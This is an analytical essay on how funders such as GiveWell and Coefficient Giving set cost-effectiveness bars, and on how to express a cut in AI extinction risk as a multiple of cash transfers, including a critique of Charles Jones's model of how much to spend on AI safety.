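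For *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), Walker, Shankar and colleagues went back to the same villages in 2023 and collected records of more than 100,000 births. The main comparison uses the 6,347 births in eligible households from 2015 to 2017, around the time of the transfers. The transfers reduced deaths before age one by 48%, or about 19 deaths per 1,000 births, and deaths before age five by 45%.

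The effect on infant deaths disappeared if a household received its last payment before the third trimester. Around the time of birth, women in recipient households worked 24 fewer hours a week, a fall of about half, and hospital deliveries rose by 45%. Walker and colleagues think rest, better nutrition and better care all contributed.

GiveWell had early results from this work in 2024 and halved the effect on deaths in its estimate. Using the full effect would not have changed the estimate much. Most households are not expecting a baby when the money arrives, so at around $1,000 per household, cash transfers are an expensive way to reach those that are. Deaths averted make up 8 to 14% of the programme's estimated value, depending on the country.

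How long recipients' consumption stays higher could matter more. In unpublished results from the Kenyan study, recipients were still spending 12% more after five to seven years, with almost no fading. Taking those results at face value would also raise the estimate to four to six times the old one. GiveWell has given them little weight so far, partly because a grant of about $400 in Uganda raised consumption after two and four years but not after nine.

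Under the new estimate, a bednet programme rated at ten times cash would have dropped to about three times cash if GiveDirectly's programme had remained the unit, although nothing about bednets had changed. In November 2025, GiveWell instead made the unit the hypothetical transfer to someone on $2.15 a day. GiveWell says it chose this unit partly because its value was almost the same as before, so old and new estimates would remain comparable.

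Keeping the benchmark fixed was reasonable, since a unit is more useful if it doesn't change, but it makes "multiples of cash" easy to misread. On GiveWell's estimates, a programme at six times the benchmark is only 1.5 to 2 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's actual transfers. Anyone who expresses the value of an AI safety grant as a multiple of cash therefore has to specify whether they mean the benchmark or the actual transfers.

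The comparison with GiveDirectly may shift again, because GiveWell has not yet worked out whether other programmes that raise incomes, including health programmes, benefit neighbours similarly. If they do, their multiples should rise too.

### Why the bars move and the unit does not

A funding bar depends on how much money a funder has. If a funder ranks every available grant from most to least cost-effective and pays for them in that order, the bar is the cost-effectiveness of the last grant it can afford. With more money, the funder gets further down the list and the bar falls. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes this policy, under which GiveWell sets the bar where it expects to be able to fund everything above it.

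| Date | GiveWell's bar (multiples of its benchmark) | Coefficient Giving's bar (its own units) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 100x |
| 2019 | – | about 1,000x |
| October 2023 | – | about 2,100x |
| Late 2025 | 8x | about 2,000x |
| Mid-2026 | 6x | about 1,000x |

In 2015, Open Philanthropy used cash itself as the bar. It expected that cash transfers could absorb very large sums for decades, and GiveWell looked as though it might run out of anything better. By the end of 2018, GiveWell had seven other top charities that it rated at roughly 5 to 15 times cash, with room for $290 million in the short term. Open Philanthropy therefore raised the bar to about 1,000x for work that helps people alive today. (It had already stopped applying the cash bar to all its giving, because of considerations about animals and future generations.)

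Falling assets and better opportunities had pushed the bar to about 2,100x by October 2023. Coefficient Giving lowered it back to about 1,000x in July 2026, mainly because it expected much more money from its main funder, Good Ventures, and from others, according to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It warned that much of this money depended on very volatile assets and might never arrive. A secondary reason was that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid later. At the new bar, a grant has to do as much good per dollar as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000, or save a year of healthy life for every $100 spent.

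In its technical update, Open Philanthropy modelled how quickly GiveWell's opportunities get worse as spending grows. In that model, the value of the last dollar is proportional to total spending raised to the power of −0.375, so doubling spending lowers the bar by 23%. GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Under the model, growth to $1 billion would lower the bar from 8x to about 5.8x, close to GiveWell's actual bar of 6x. The match may be partly luck, because GiveWell lowered its bar before Coefficient Giving announced the $1 billion commitment. GiveWell estimates that lowering the bar may lead to about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made.

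A funder's wealth doesn't affect how much a poor family gains when its consumption doubles, so it is no reason to change the unit. A programme at seven times the benchmark fell short of GiveWell's bar in late 2025 but cleared it by May 2026 because GiveWell had lowered the bar.

When Open Philanthropy doubled the moral weight it gave to health, the typical GiveWell charity's score rose by about 25%. At the same time, growing assets and other changes lowered the funding bar by about 20%, so the stated figure stayed at about 1,000x even though the standard was now less demanding.

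### Do two evaluators' multiples mean the same thing?

Coefficient Giving supports GiveWell's grants alongside its own, so it needs to know how the two bars compare. If one bar were higher, moving money towards the grants held to it would do more good.

A dollar at GiveWell's benchmark produces about 0.0033 doublings of consumption, or 0.0023 natural-log units. Multiplying by $50,000 converts this to about 115 of Coefficient Giving's units. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes two further adjustments. Coefficient Giving puts 25% more weight on health than GiveWell does, and about 77% of the benefits from GiveWell's grants come through health, so this raises the figure by 19%. It then multiplies by what it calls a "fudge factor" of 1.6. The result is about 220 units for each multiple of GiveWell's benchmark, which is why Coefficient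 Giving equates 9x with about 2,000x, and 4.5x with about 1,000x.

The fudge factor accounts for how the two organisations can estimate the same grant differently. In 2022, and again with new grants in 2025, they analysed samples of each other's grants. The table shows how many times higher Coefficient Giving's estimates were than GiveWell's.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's grants | about 1.1 | 1.11 |
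| Coefficient Giving's grants | 1.27 | about 3 |
| Correction adopted | 1.18 | 1.6 |

The close agreement on GiveWell's grants is reassuring, but less so than it looks. GiveWell discounts the evidence more heavily but also counts indirect benefits that Coefficient Giving leaves out, such as the extra income that comes from better health, and these differences largely cancel out. The two organisations also use similar moral weights, partly by design.

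Many of Coefficient Giving's own grants support policy work and research, where it expects a few large successes to make up for many failures. The estimated value of these grants depends on judgements such as how likely a campaign is to succeed and how long its effects will last. Coefficient Giving could not isolate the reasons for the threefold gap because different researchers had looked at different grants in the two years. It now thinks the 2022 correction was probably too small.

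The 1.6 gives equal weight to both teams' views. The exercise compared estimates with other estimates, so it cannot show which team was closer to the truth. There is some reason to side with GiveWell. In 2019, Open Philanthropy collected rough calculations for 33 of its large grants in US policy and science, worth $73 million in total. All 33 met the 100x bar it had been using, but only eight reached 1,000x. The staff who investigated the grants had done the calculations, usually for grants they already wanted to recommend, and Open Philanthropy thought better calculations would probably make the work look weaker.

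GiveWell puts less weight on the whole comparison. It told Coefficient Giving that estimates for speculative work are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions". That warning was about grants to help people alive today, for which evaluators can draw on statistics about incomes and deaths. Estimating how an AI safety grant affects the risk of catastrophe requires further guesses about how likely the catastrophe is, how much the grant changes that likelihood, and how much would be lost. If one evaluator's three guesses were each three times another's, their final estimates would differ by a factor of 27.

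Disagreement this large would make small multiples nearly useless. A grant that one team puts at twice the bar would fall below it if another team's estimate were a third as high, while a grant at 100 times the bar would still clear it if the estimate were divided by 27. The 1.6 correction would not help, because it comes from a different kind of grant and from a gap that more than doubled between two samples. AI safety funders would need to measure their own gap by having two teams estimate the same grants separately before anyone relied on either team's numbers.

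## Converting a cut in AI risk into multiples of cash

GiveWell's method needs little change to cover a cut in extinction risk. An evaluator counts the deaths averted, values each one in doublings of consumption, and divides the total by the cost, then by the value of a dollar given as cash. Most of these inputs are uncertain by a factor of about two. The exception is the cost of lowering the probability of extinction by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), for which published estimates range from under $2 million to more than $70 billion.

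### The conversion, counting only people alive now

Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so lowering its probability by one basis point averts 800,000 deaths in expectation. That figure is an average, because the work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference.

Take 100 units of value per death averted as a round figure. A basis point is then worth 80 million units. If it costs $1 billion, each dollar produces 0.08 units, about 27 times the 0.003 units that a dollar produces at GiveWell's benchmark. In general:

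multiple of the benchmark = (800,000 × units per death) ÷ (price per basis point × 0.003)

GiveWell's actual weights depend on age. Interpolating linearly between the published weights and applying them to the world's current age structure gives an average weight of roughly 90.

| Price of one basis point | Multiple at 100 units per death | Multiple at 90 units per death |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 270x | 240x |
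| $1 billion | 27x | 24x |
| $4.4 billion | 6x | 5.5x |
| $20 billion | 1.3x | 1.2x |

At 90 units, the formula simplifies to $24 billion divided by the price per basis point. A funder using GiveWell's bar of 6x could therefore pay up to $4 billion per basis point, or $4.4 billion at 100 units.

GiveDirectly's actual transfers do three to four times as much good per dollar as the benchmark, so an AI safety grant beats them only if it cuts risk for less than about $6 billion to $8 billion per basis point. At $20 billion per basis point, the grant would do slightly more good per dollar than the benchmark but much less than GiveDirectly's transfers.

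Coefficient Giving's bar for global health work provides a check on the formula. The funder will pay $100 to save a year of healthy life. If each of the 800,000 people saved lives another 40 years, a one-basis-point cut in risk saves 32 million years and is worth $3.2 billion. Coefficient Giving equates its bar with 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, but at 4.5x the formula would allow $5.3 billion. Most of that gap comes from the 1.6 "fudge factor" in Coefficient Giving's conversion.

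A cruder check is to multiply 800,000 deaths by $5,000, roughly what GiveWell's recommended charities spend to save a life, which gives $4 billion. The agreement supports the arithmetic but little else, since all three figures reflect what the same small group of funders pays for health in poor countries. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* pointed out that the $10 million value of a statistical life is about 2,000 times the $5,000, and using it would value a basis point at $8 trillion.

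### How much the moral weights matter

The weight of 90 is open to challenge, but any likely change would not matter much here. In 2017, GiveWell estimated the weights implied by the choices of governments and global health organisations. Relative to a value of 1 for doubling consumption, the weights were about 93 for the death of a child under five and 75 for the death of anyone older. GiveWell also discusses the possibility that further research could lead it to double the value it puts on consumption, which would halve every multiple in the table.

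Asking poor people directly has not settled how to weigh saving lives against giving cash. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes a new attempt in 2025. The researchers had people explain the choices back to check that they understood, gave them time to think, and tried techniques meant to reward honest answers. The answers were still no more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the respondents in Kenya said they would choose a programme that saved one more child over a cash programme, however many more people received cash, so no multiple of cash can be calculated from their answers.

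The conversion leaves out future generations, which some donors would count as most of what extinction destroys. It also leaves out lesser disasters that AI safety work might prevent, so it may understate the value of that work even for people alive now. On the other hand, some existential catastrophes would not cause extinction. Most people would survive a permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, so reducing its probability by one basis point would not avert 800,000 deaths.

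### What a grant would have to achieve

Coefficient Giving may give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. To meet a bar of six times the value of cash transfers, that money would have to lower the probability of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000.

How ambitious that cut is depends partly on the size of the risk. In a forecasting tournament published in 2023, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists put it at 3%. A cut of a quarter of a basis point would remove about 1/150 of the risk on the lower estimate and 1/1,200 on the higher one.

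A $1 million grant would need to lower the probability of extinction by one in 40 million. The AI forecaster estimated that a grant of this size would raise the campaign group ControlAI's chance of reaching 250 parliamentary supporters by 31 percentage points. If that were the grant's only effect, reaching the target would have to lower the probability of extinction by about one in 12 million.

The required effect is small, but that doesn't make it any easier to tell whether a grant has achieved it. No evidence would distinguish an effect of one in 12 million from one of one in 12 billion, and people have no useful intuition about the difference either. The campaign could also make matters worse by an equally tiny amount.

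### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

"Dollars per basis point" can mean the most a donor should be willing to pay to cut risk by one basis point, or what that cut would cost. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) blames confusion between the two for inflated valuations of work on the long-term future. The essay, which the charity adviser SoGive commissioned some years before its publication, uses good headphones as an example. NunoSempere valued a pair at $6,000 to $100,000 in better mood and productivity, and would have paid $6,000 if there had been no alternative. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish.

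The $4 billion that a 6x bar implies is a value, meaning the most a donor should pay. The formula should use a cost instead, because using a value makes the calculation circular. For example, NunoSempere lists an answer of $3.5 billion from a forum user called Khorton, who worked from the cost of saving people alive now. Entering that figure in the formula gives 7x, roughly the standard that funders of those life-saving programmes were already applying. NunoSempere's own earlier answer, also derived from the standards of global health funders, was upwards of $70 billion.

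People can also work backwards from a conclusion to a price without noticing. Suppose a donor feels that AI safety grants are 10 to 100 times as good as a GiveWell grant at 6x. That implies a price of $40 million to $400 million per basis point. The next person to use this price may mistake it for an independent estimate and conclude that AI safety beats global health by 10 to 100 times, which was the donor's starting assumption.

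### Estimates of the cost

The most reused figure comes from Linch, a grantmaker and forum writer, who answered a question about how much money would be worth spending to avert a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. Linch gave a range of $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the grants then available. In 2022, Linch called the range off-the-cuff, leaned towards a higher figure, and worried that others would base too much on it. At least one set of private estimates does work backwards from it, according to NunoSempere.

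NunoSempere instead divided what the AI safety community has cost by what it may have achieved:

price per basis point = (people × annual cost × years worked) ÷ basis points of risk removed

The inputs were 300 to 10,000 people, $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, three to seven years of work so far, and a total reduction in existential risk of 0.01% to 2%. Simulating many combinations gave a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. SoGive suspected that the community was smaller, that its careers were shorter, and that it had removed more risk than these inputs implied, all of which would lower the cost per basis point. It also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise it.

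These inputs are now dated. The headcount started from a 2022 estimate of 100 to 800 full-time workers, widened to allow for growth and for relevant research done under other names. By September 2025 the field had roughly 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of them technical. A better headcount narrows the range but does not reduce its largest source of uncertainty, the amount of risk removed.

A simple workforce model asks instead what one more person would add. It counts in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 of them make a basis point. The model assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. At the 350 workers it assumes, one more career averts:

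20% ÷ (350 × ln 100,000) ≈ 49 microdooms

If a career costs $500,000, near the middle of NunoSempere's range, reducing risk by one basis point costs about $1 million. With 1,100 workers, the same formula gives only 16 microdooms per career, and the cost rises to about $3.2 million per basis point.

The model's logarithmic curve implies that the first 350 workers in the field had already cut the risk by about ten percentage points. NunoSempere considered 2% a reasonable upper limit for the whole community. The modest-looking result of 49 microdooms comes from the same curve, so anyone who finds ten points implausible should also reject that result.

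The estimate depends heavily on the curve's shape, as two variants show. If growth from 350 to 10,000 workers reduced risk linearly by ten percentage points, each additional career would avert 10 microdooms. If the existing 350 workers had already reduced risk by ten points, and a tenth of them had done 90% of the work, the average contribution would be 286 microdooms and the median 31. The average would be higher than the contribution of a worker at the 90th percentile.

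Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a calculator for comparing projects across causes, and explains that users supply the inputs. According to an essay by NunoSempere, the defaults include a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, which the essay converts to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. This looks like an error. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, and dividing those amounts by 60 gives $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The essay's figures would be right only if the same money cut the risk by 50 percentage points. The correction lowers the multiple of cash from 6,000x–15,000x to 72x–180x. The defaults were meant to illustrate the calculator rather than to recommend a price.

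A more recent estimate comes from a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. It puts the cost of AI safety at $1.2 million per microdoom of risk reduction, or $120 million per basis point. According to *Introducing Impact List* (2026), the site's estimates come mostly from language models, with some manual review. The models rely heavily on existing research by effective altruists, so this figure is not independent of the older ones. The site also gives a cost of $137 per life saved, but that counts everyone expected to live over the next century and treats 80 healthy years as a life. Counting only the deaths of people alive now, $120 million per basis point comes to $150 per death averted.

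NunoSempere also proposed two outer limits that do not depend on any project's record. The essay calculates the ambitious price by dividing the money available for reducing existential risk, put at $3 billion to $15 billion, by a total risk of 7 to 30%. The average result is $5.4 million per basis point, a price at which donors could afford to eliminate the whole risk. This calculation does not show whether any project can reduce risk at that price. The result also depends heavily on the estimated risk: with $9 billion to spend and the forecasters' 0.38% risk, the affordable price would be about $240 million per basis point.

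The essay's upper limit comes from an imagined project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. That project would cost about $3 billion per basis point. NunoSempere would reject anything more expensive as a sign of gross inefficiency, or of a donor swayed entirely by a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

| Method | Price per basis point | Multiple at 90 units per death |
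|---|---|---|
| One more career, 350 workers in the field | $1 million | 24,000x |
| One more career, 1,100 workers in the field | $3.2 million | 7,500x |
| All available money divided by all the risk | $5.4 million | 4,400x |
| Cost of the safety community divided by its effect | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 19x to 13,000x |
| Estimate by language models | $120 million | 200x |
| Calculator defaults, corrected | $133 million to $333 million | 72x to 180x |
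| Gut feeling about available grants | $100 million to $1 billion | 24x to 240x |
| Largest project humanity could mount | $3 billion | 8x |

All of these prices meet GiveWell's threshold of 6x, including the one at which NunoSempere would turn a project down. For a donor who accepts any of them, beating cash is too easy a test to help choose between AI safety grants. But their agreement should not persuade a sceptic, because most people who publish such prices already think the work reduces risk, and someone who thinks it achieves nothing has no price to publish.

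### Which inputs drive the spread

In NunoSempere's model of the safety community, the highest value for risk removed is 200 times the lowest. The highest headcount is 33 times the lowest, while pay and years worked each vary by only a little over a factor of two. If the ranges describe similar distributions on a logarithmic scale, the guess about risk removed accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the price. Headcount accounts for most of the rest, so better salary data would barely improve the estimate.

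The choice of average matters even more. In NunoSempere's model, the median simulated price is $26.7 million per basis point, while the mean is $93.8 billion. The mean is so much higher because in some simulations the community achieved almost nothing, which made the price per basis point extremely high.

A simpler example shows why the mean price is misleading. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to reduce AI risk by 100 basis points or by 0.01. The price per basis point is then either $10 million or $100 billion, which averages about $50 billion. But the expected reduction is about 50 basis points, at about $20 million each. A donor who wants to do the most expected good should average the basis points bought per dollar.

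NunoSempere also gives the mean number of basis points per dollar, 0.136 per $1 million, or about $7.4 million per basis point. The same simulations can yield a multiple of 0.26x from the mean price, 900x from the median price, or about 3,300x from the mean number of basis points per dollar. The 3,300x is the right multiple for a risk-neutral donor, but it depends most on the simulations in which the community did extremely well.

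Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes one response to this problem. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities opened a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including AI. Rethink Priorities' newer model assigns weights to years of life and doublings of income, which comes close to the conversion above. It produces a distribution of results for each fund. Some of the worldviews it combines give progressively less weight to results above the 97.5th percentile. Rethink Priorities admits that this threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the results. It also says that nobody has settled how total extinction risk divides between AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and that small changes in these shares can move a significant part of the budget.

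When the inputs are judgements, it matters who makes them. A commenter on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* objected that half the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that no one on the team seemed to have a special interest in global health. This does not show that the inputs are biased, but if they are, no existing measurement could correct them.

The work may also do harm. By design, NunoSempere's model includes only the good the community has done, although according to the essay, people from the closely related rationality community were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Warnings about powerful AI may have attracted people who wanted to build it. The older Rethink Priorities calculator allowed for harm. Its defaults for a small project on AI misalignment gave roughly a 97% chance of no effect and, if there was an effect,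 a 30% chance that it was harmful. The default harm was only 30% as large as the benefit, so including it lowered the expected value by about 13%. If harm and benefit were equally large, the reduction would be 43%, and if they were also equally likely, the expected value would be zero.

The calculation is still useful. It shows a donor which belief most affects the result, and it helps two people who disagree about a grant find out whether they disagree about the risk, the effect of the grant or the value of a life. But the result only restates those beliefs in units of cash. GiveWell (2026) warns against taking even its own estimates literally, and says that its process aims mainly to establish whether a programme clears the bar, rather than to rank those above it. An AI safety estimate of 240x should not be read more precisely than GiveWell's estimates.

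### How AI changes the value of cash and of lives saved

Advanced AI could also change how much good cash transfers and bednets do, so the other side of the comparison is not fixed either.

Suppose a charity saves someone who would otherwise have lived another 40 years, and an AI catastrophe is certain to kill everyone in five. The person gets five years instead of 40, a loss of 87.5%. If the catastrophe has a 10% probability, the expected loss is 8.75%. A programme whose 6x multiple comes entirely from saving lives would fall to 5.5x with a 10% probability of catastrophe and to 0.75x if the catastrophe were certain.

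This assumes that the value of averting a death is proportional to the years of life gained, but GiveWell bases its weights only partly on years. Its formula for how the weights vary with age gives 30% to remaining years of life, 60% to donors' views, and 10% to a staff member's weights. Someone who counts the grief a child's death causes now would apply a smaller discount.

Cash loses less value in a catastrophe because people spend much of it soon. GiveWell's benchmark is a one-year gain in consumption, so a catastrophe in year five would not reduce it. GiveDirectly's actual transfers would lose any gains that came after the catastrophe. If those later gains are ignored, its transfers would overtake a life-saving programme at 6x once the chance of a catastrophe in year five reached between 40% and 60%. At the probabilities most forecasters give, the life-saving programme stays ahead.

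The discount applies to AI safety too. Someone saved from a catastrophe in five years will have 35 years left rather than 40, and will still face whatever other risks remain. Short timelines therefore reduce the value of AI safety work relative to cash given today, unless they also make that work more effective or more urgent. They change its value relative to bednets less, because a later catastrophe could cut short the lives saved by either.

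A good outcome from AI could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid later, which is one of Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending faster now. Under logarithmic utility, if a recipient's consumption rises from $785 a year to $7,850, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good. Cash saved for the 2030s might therefore do much less good than the same amount given today.

That doesn't make saving a child now less important. A cure for malaria in 2032 will not help a child who dies of it in 2026, and a child who survives may live to enjoy the growth. If someone saved today spends 35 years at ten times their expected consumption, they gain about 3.3 doublings a year, or 116 units in total. That is more than the 90 units for averting the death, and counting it would raise the value of both bednets and AI safety work relative to cash given now.

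These effects make it hard to turn a forecast of when AI will arrive into a discount rate. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues for discounting later benefits more heavily because of transformative AI (TAI), and uses rates of 3% and 5% for different forecasts. At 3% a year, an income gain 20 years from now keeps 55% of its value, and at 5% it keeps 38%. A commenter on the post objects that AI could take years to affect the poorest countries after it arrives, and that the lives saved might become longer or better. For life-saving programmes, the commenter would discount only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe.

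It seems better to separate the risk of extinction from AI's other effects, since AI's arrival alone does not destroy the benefit. Rethink Priorities also does this. Its model accounts for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's impact short, then applies a multiplier for everything else AI might do to the fund's work. The user has to guess the multiplier, which can be above or below 1.

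## What people would pay to reduce AI risk, and why that is a different number

If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about this size to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for inflation and income growth, now puts this value at $14.2 million.

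The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's US income per head (about $86,000). Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the risk might arrive, that is roughly 5 to 10% of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

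The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. Whether to spend anything also depends on how much of that risk the money would remove, so Jones built a model that includes both.

### Jones's model

One representative person stands for the whole population and divides each year's income between consumption and AI safety. A catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and it would end all later consumption. The person is selfish and puts no value on future generations. Spending lowers the risk along a curve with diminishing returns:

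risk = unavoidable part + avoidable part × e^(−effectiveness × spending)

In the baseline case, the risk starts at 1%, and no amount of money can remove half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the other half, which brings the risk down to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would bring it to 0.625%. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption:

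value of a dollar consumed now = fall in risk per dollar × value of the life ahead

Each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Someone who has cut their consumption in half values an extra dollar four times as much as before. The $10 million value of the life ahead is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones reduces this multiple to about 120, because people will have fewer years left when the risk arrives and because the model discounts the future by 1% a year.

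In the model's baseline, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations | Best annual spending at another value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% | 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% | 5.9% at a share of 20% |
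| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% | 7.2% at a share of 20% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | 8.3% at $5 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 | 10.2% at 20 years |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from these ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending was ineffective. Giving some weight to one future generation, the same size as the present one, raised the average to 18.4%.

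One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we’re spending now".

Jones chose the range for effectiveness without any data on what safety spending achieves, and his formula leaves out the possibility that spending raises the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* feared that $100 billion a year of government money could leave the world worse off than no money. In his slides from August 2025, Jones calls $100 billion straightforward to justify.

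It is also unclear what the money would buy. The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If they slow it down, the delay in AI's benefits has to be counted along with the spending. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like this one assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and leave out its incentives. Someone who thinks it would have reasons to leave people alone should use a lower initial estimate of the risk.

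### An apparent mistake in the units

Jones's headline results are hard to reconcile with his own inputs. US GDP is about $31 trillion, and in the baseline, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk by 25 basis points, so each basis point costs about $1.2 trillion. But at $10 million per life, a one-basis-point cut is worth only $340 billion in total to 340 million Americans. The spending therefore costs more than three times what it is worth, yet optimal spending in the model is equivalent to 1.6 years' GDP.

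The cause seems to be a mismatch in time periods. The model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending, but treats the sacrifice as lasting one year when it compares that spending with the value of a life. A life worth 120 years of consumption is worth only 12 ten-year periods of consumption, so the model appears to overstate the benefits by a factor of ten relative to the costs.

Correcting this would have the same effect as dividing the starting risk by ten. Jones says that a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending, so after the correction the baseline risk of 1% wouldn't either. Some spending would be justified in only about 15% of the simulations, rather than two-thirds.

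Large spending would then be justified only if the risk were higher. At a 5% risk, the corrected model would recommend spending 8.3% of GDP a year, the figure Jones reports for a 0.5% risk. A 5% risk isn't an extreme assumption. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

The effectiveness of spending matters at least as much. Even the first basis point of risk reduction costs about $900 billion in the baseline, roughly 300 times the price at which NunoSempere would reject a project as grossly inefficient. If good projects exist at anything like the prices people in AI safety quote, the first few billion dollars would be worth spending even at a risk well below 1%. The correction undermines the claim that most plausible assumptions justify spending 1% of GDP, but it does not show that current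 spending is high enough.

### Three questions about a dollar figure

NunoSempere distinguishes three questions that a dollar figure for reducing existential risk can answer. The table gives an answer to each for a reduction of one basis point.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the cut worth to the people it protects? | 340 million Americans × $10 million × 0.01% | $340 billion |
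| What price would match the best global health giving? | 8 billion people × $5,000 × 0.01% | $4 billion |
| What is the lowest price at which anyone can buy it? | Cost of the best project ÷ basis points it removes | Unknown; estimates start at about $1 million |

Jones's method addresses the first question. Someone choosing between AI safety and bednets needs the answer to the second question, to compare with the price of the AI safety project they are considering. Someone who has already decided to fund AI safety needs the answer to the third.

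In NunoSempere's headphones example, the headphones were worth $6,000, which answers the first question, and an excellent pair costs $500, which answers the third. The example can be extended to the second question by adding $200 earplugs that give the same quiet. Even $500 would then be too much to pay for headphones, however much the quiet was worth.

Treating what people would pay to reduce AI risk as a comparison with cash can make a project look much better than it is. Suppose a project lowers the risk by one basis point for $1 billion. Americans get $340 of benefit for each dollar spent, but the project rates 24x on GiveWell's scale, not 340x. At $340 billion per basis point, a project would break even for Americans but do only about 7% as much good per dollar as GiveWell's benchmark.

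NunoSempere cites an interview in which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned a value of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point. The figure seems to have been a threshold for beating global development work. A donor could accept that threshold and still refuse to pay $20 billion for a basis point, because one might be available for less.

### $10 million and $5,000

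A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected to Jones that spending $10 million to save one life from AI seems wasteful if charities can save one for about $5,000. The commenter argued that the same money would save far more lives through global health work, and with near-certainty.

But the $10 million measures how much people value preventing a death, while the $5,000 is roughly what it costs a charity to prevent one more. It doesn't measure how much a parent in Malawi values a child's life. If bednets became half as expensive, the cost would fall to about $2,500 and the child's life would be worth as much as before. Similarly, an American who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death may be able to avoid it with a $20 smoke alarm.

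The figure to compare with $5,000 is the cost of AI safety work per expected death averted. That cost is $1,250, a quarter of the charities' price, if reducing risk costs $1 billion per basis point, and $25,000, five times their price, if it costs $20 billion. Neither comparison uses the $10 million.

The objection works against a donor who treats the $10 million as a reason to choose AI safety over bednets. Bednets save lives too, so a high value of life strengthens the case for both. The person who had posted Jones's paper replied that Jones was making a different argument, aimed at policymakers. Jones counted American lives over the next two decades because government cost-benefit analyses do much the same.

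### Whose dollars count

What people would pay for safety depends on what they can afford. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a published comment on Jones, reports that income per person and estimates of the value of a statistical life are both about half as high in Europe as in the United States. Lashkari cites research finding that a 1% rise in income raises that value by about 0.5 to 1%.

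If the value of a statistical life is proportional to income, it is about $140,000 for a person living on $785 a year, the poverty line behind GiveWell's benchmark. If it rises half as fast as income, it is about $1.2 million. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the people economists usually study, but both are far below $10 million.

The difference matters for disasters that would kill some people and spare others. Suppose one project would prevent an AI-assisted attack that would kill 1,000 Americans, and another would prevent one that would kill 1,000 people living on $785 a year. If the amount people would pay is proportional to their income, the total is $10 billion for the first project and $140 million for the second. GiveWell's moral weights vary with age but not with income, so both projects would produce the same number of units if the victims were the same ages.

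Cash benchmarking also compares safety spending with giving the money to a very poor household, whereas Jones's model compares it with consumption by an average American. Open Philanthropy estimates that a dollar does about 100 times as much good for the poor household, so an AI safety project has to do much more good per dollar to match a cash transfer.

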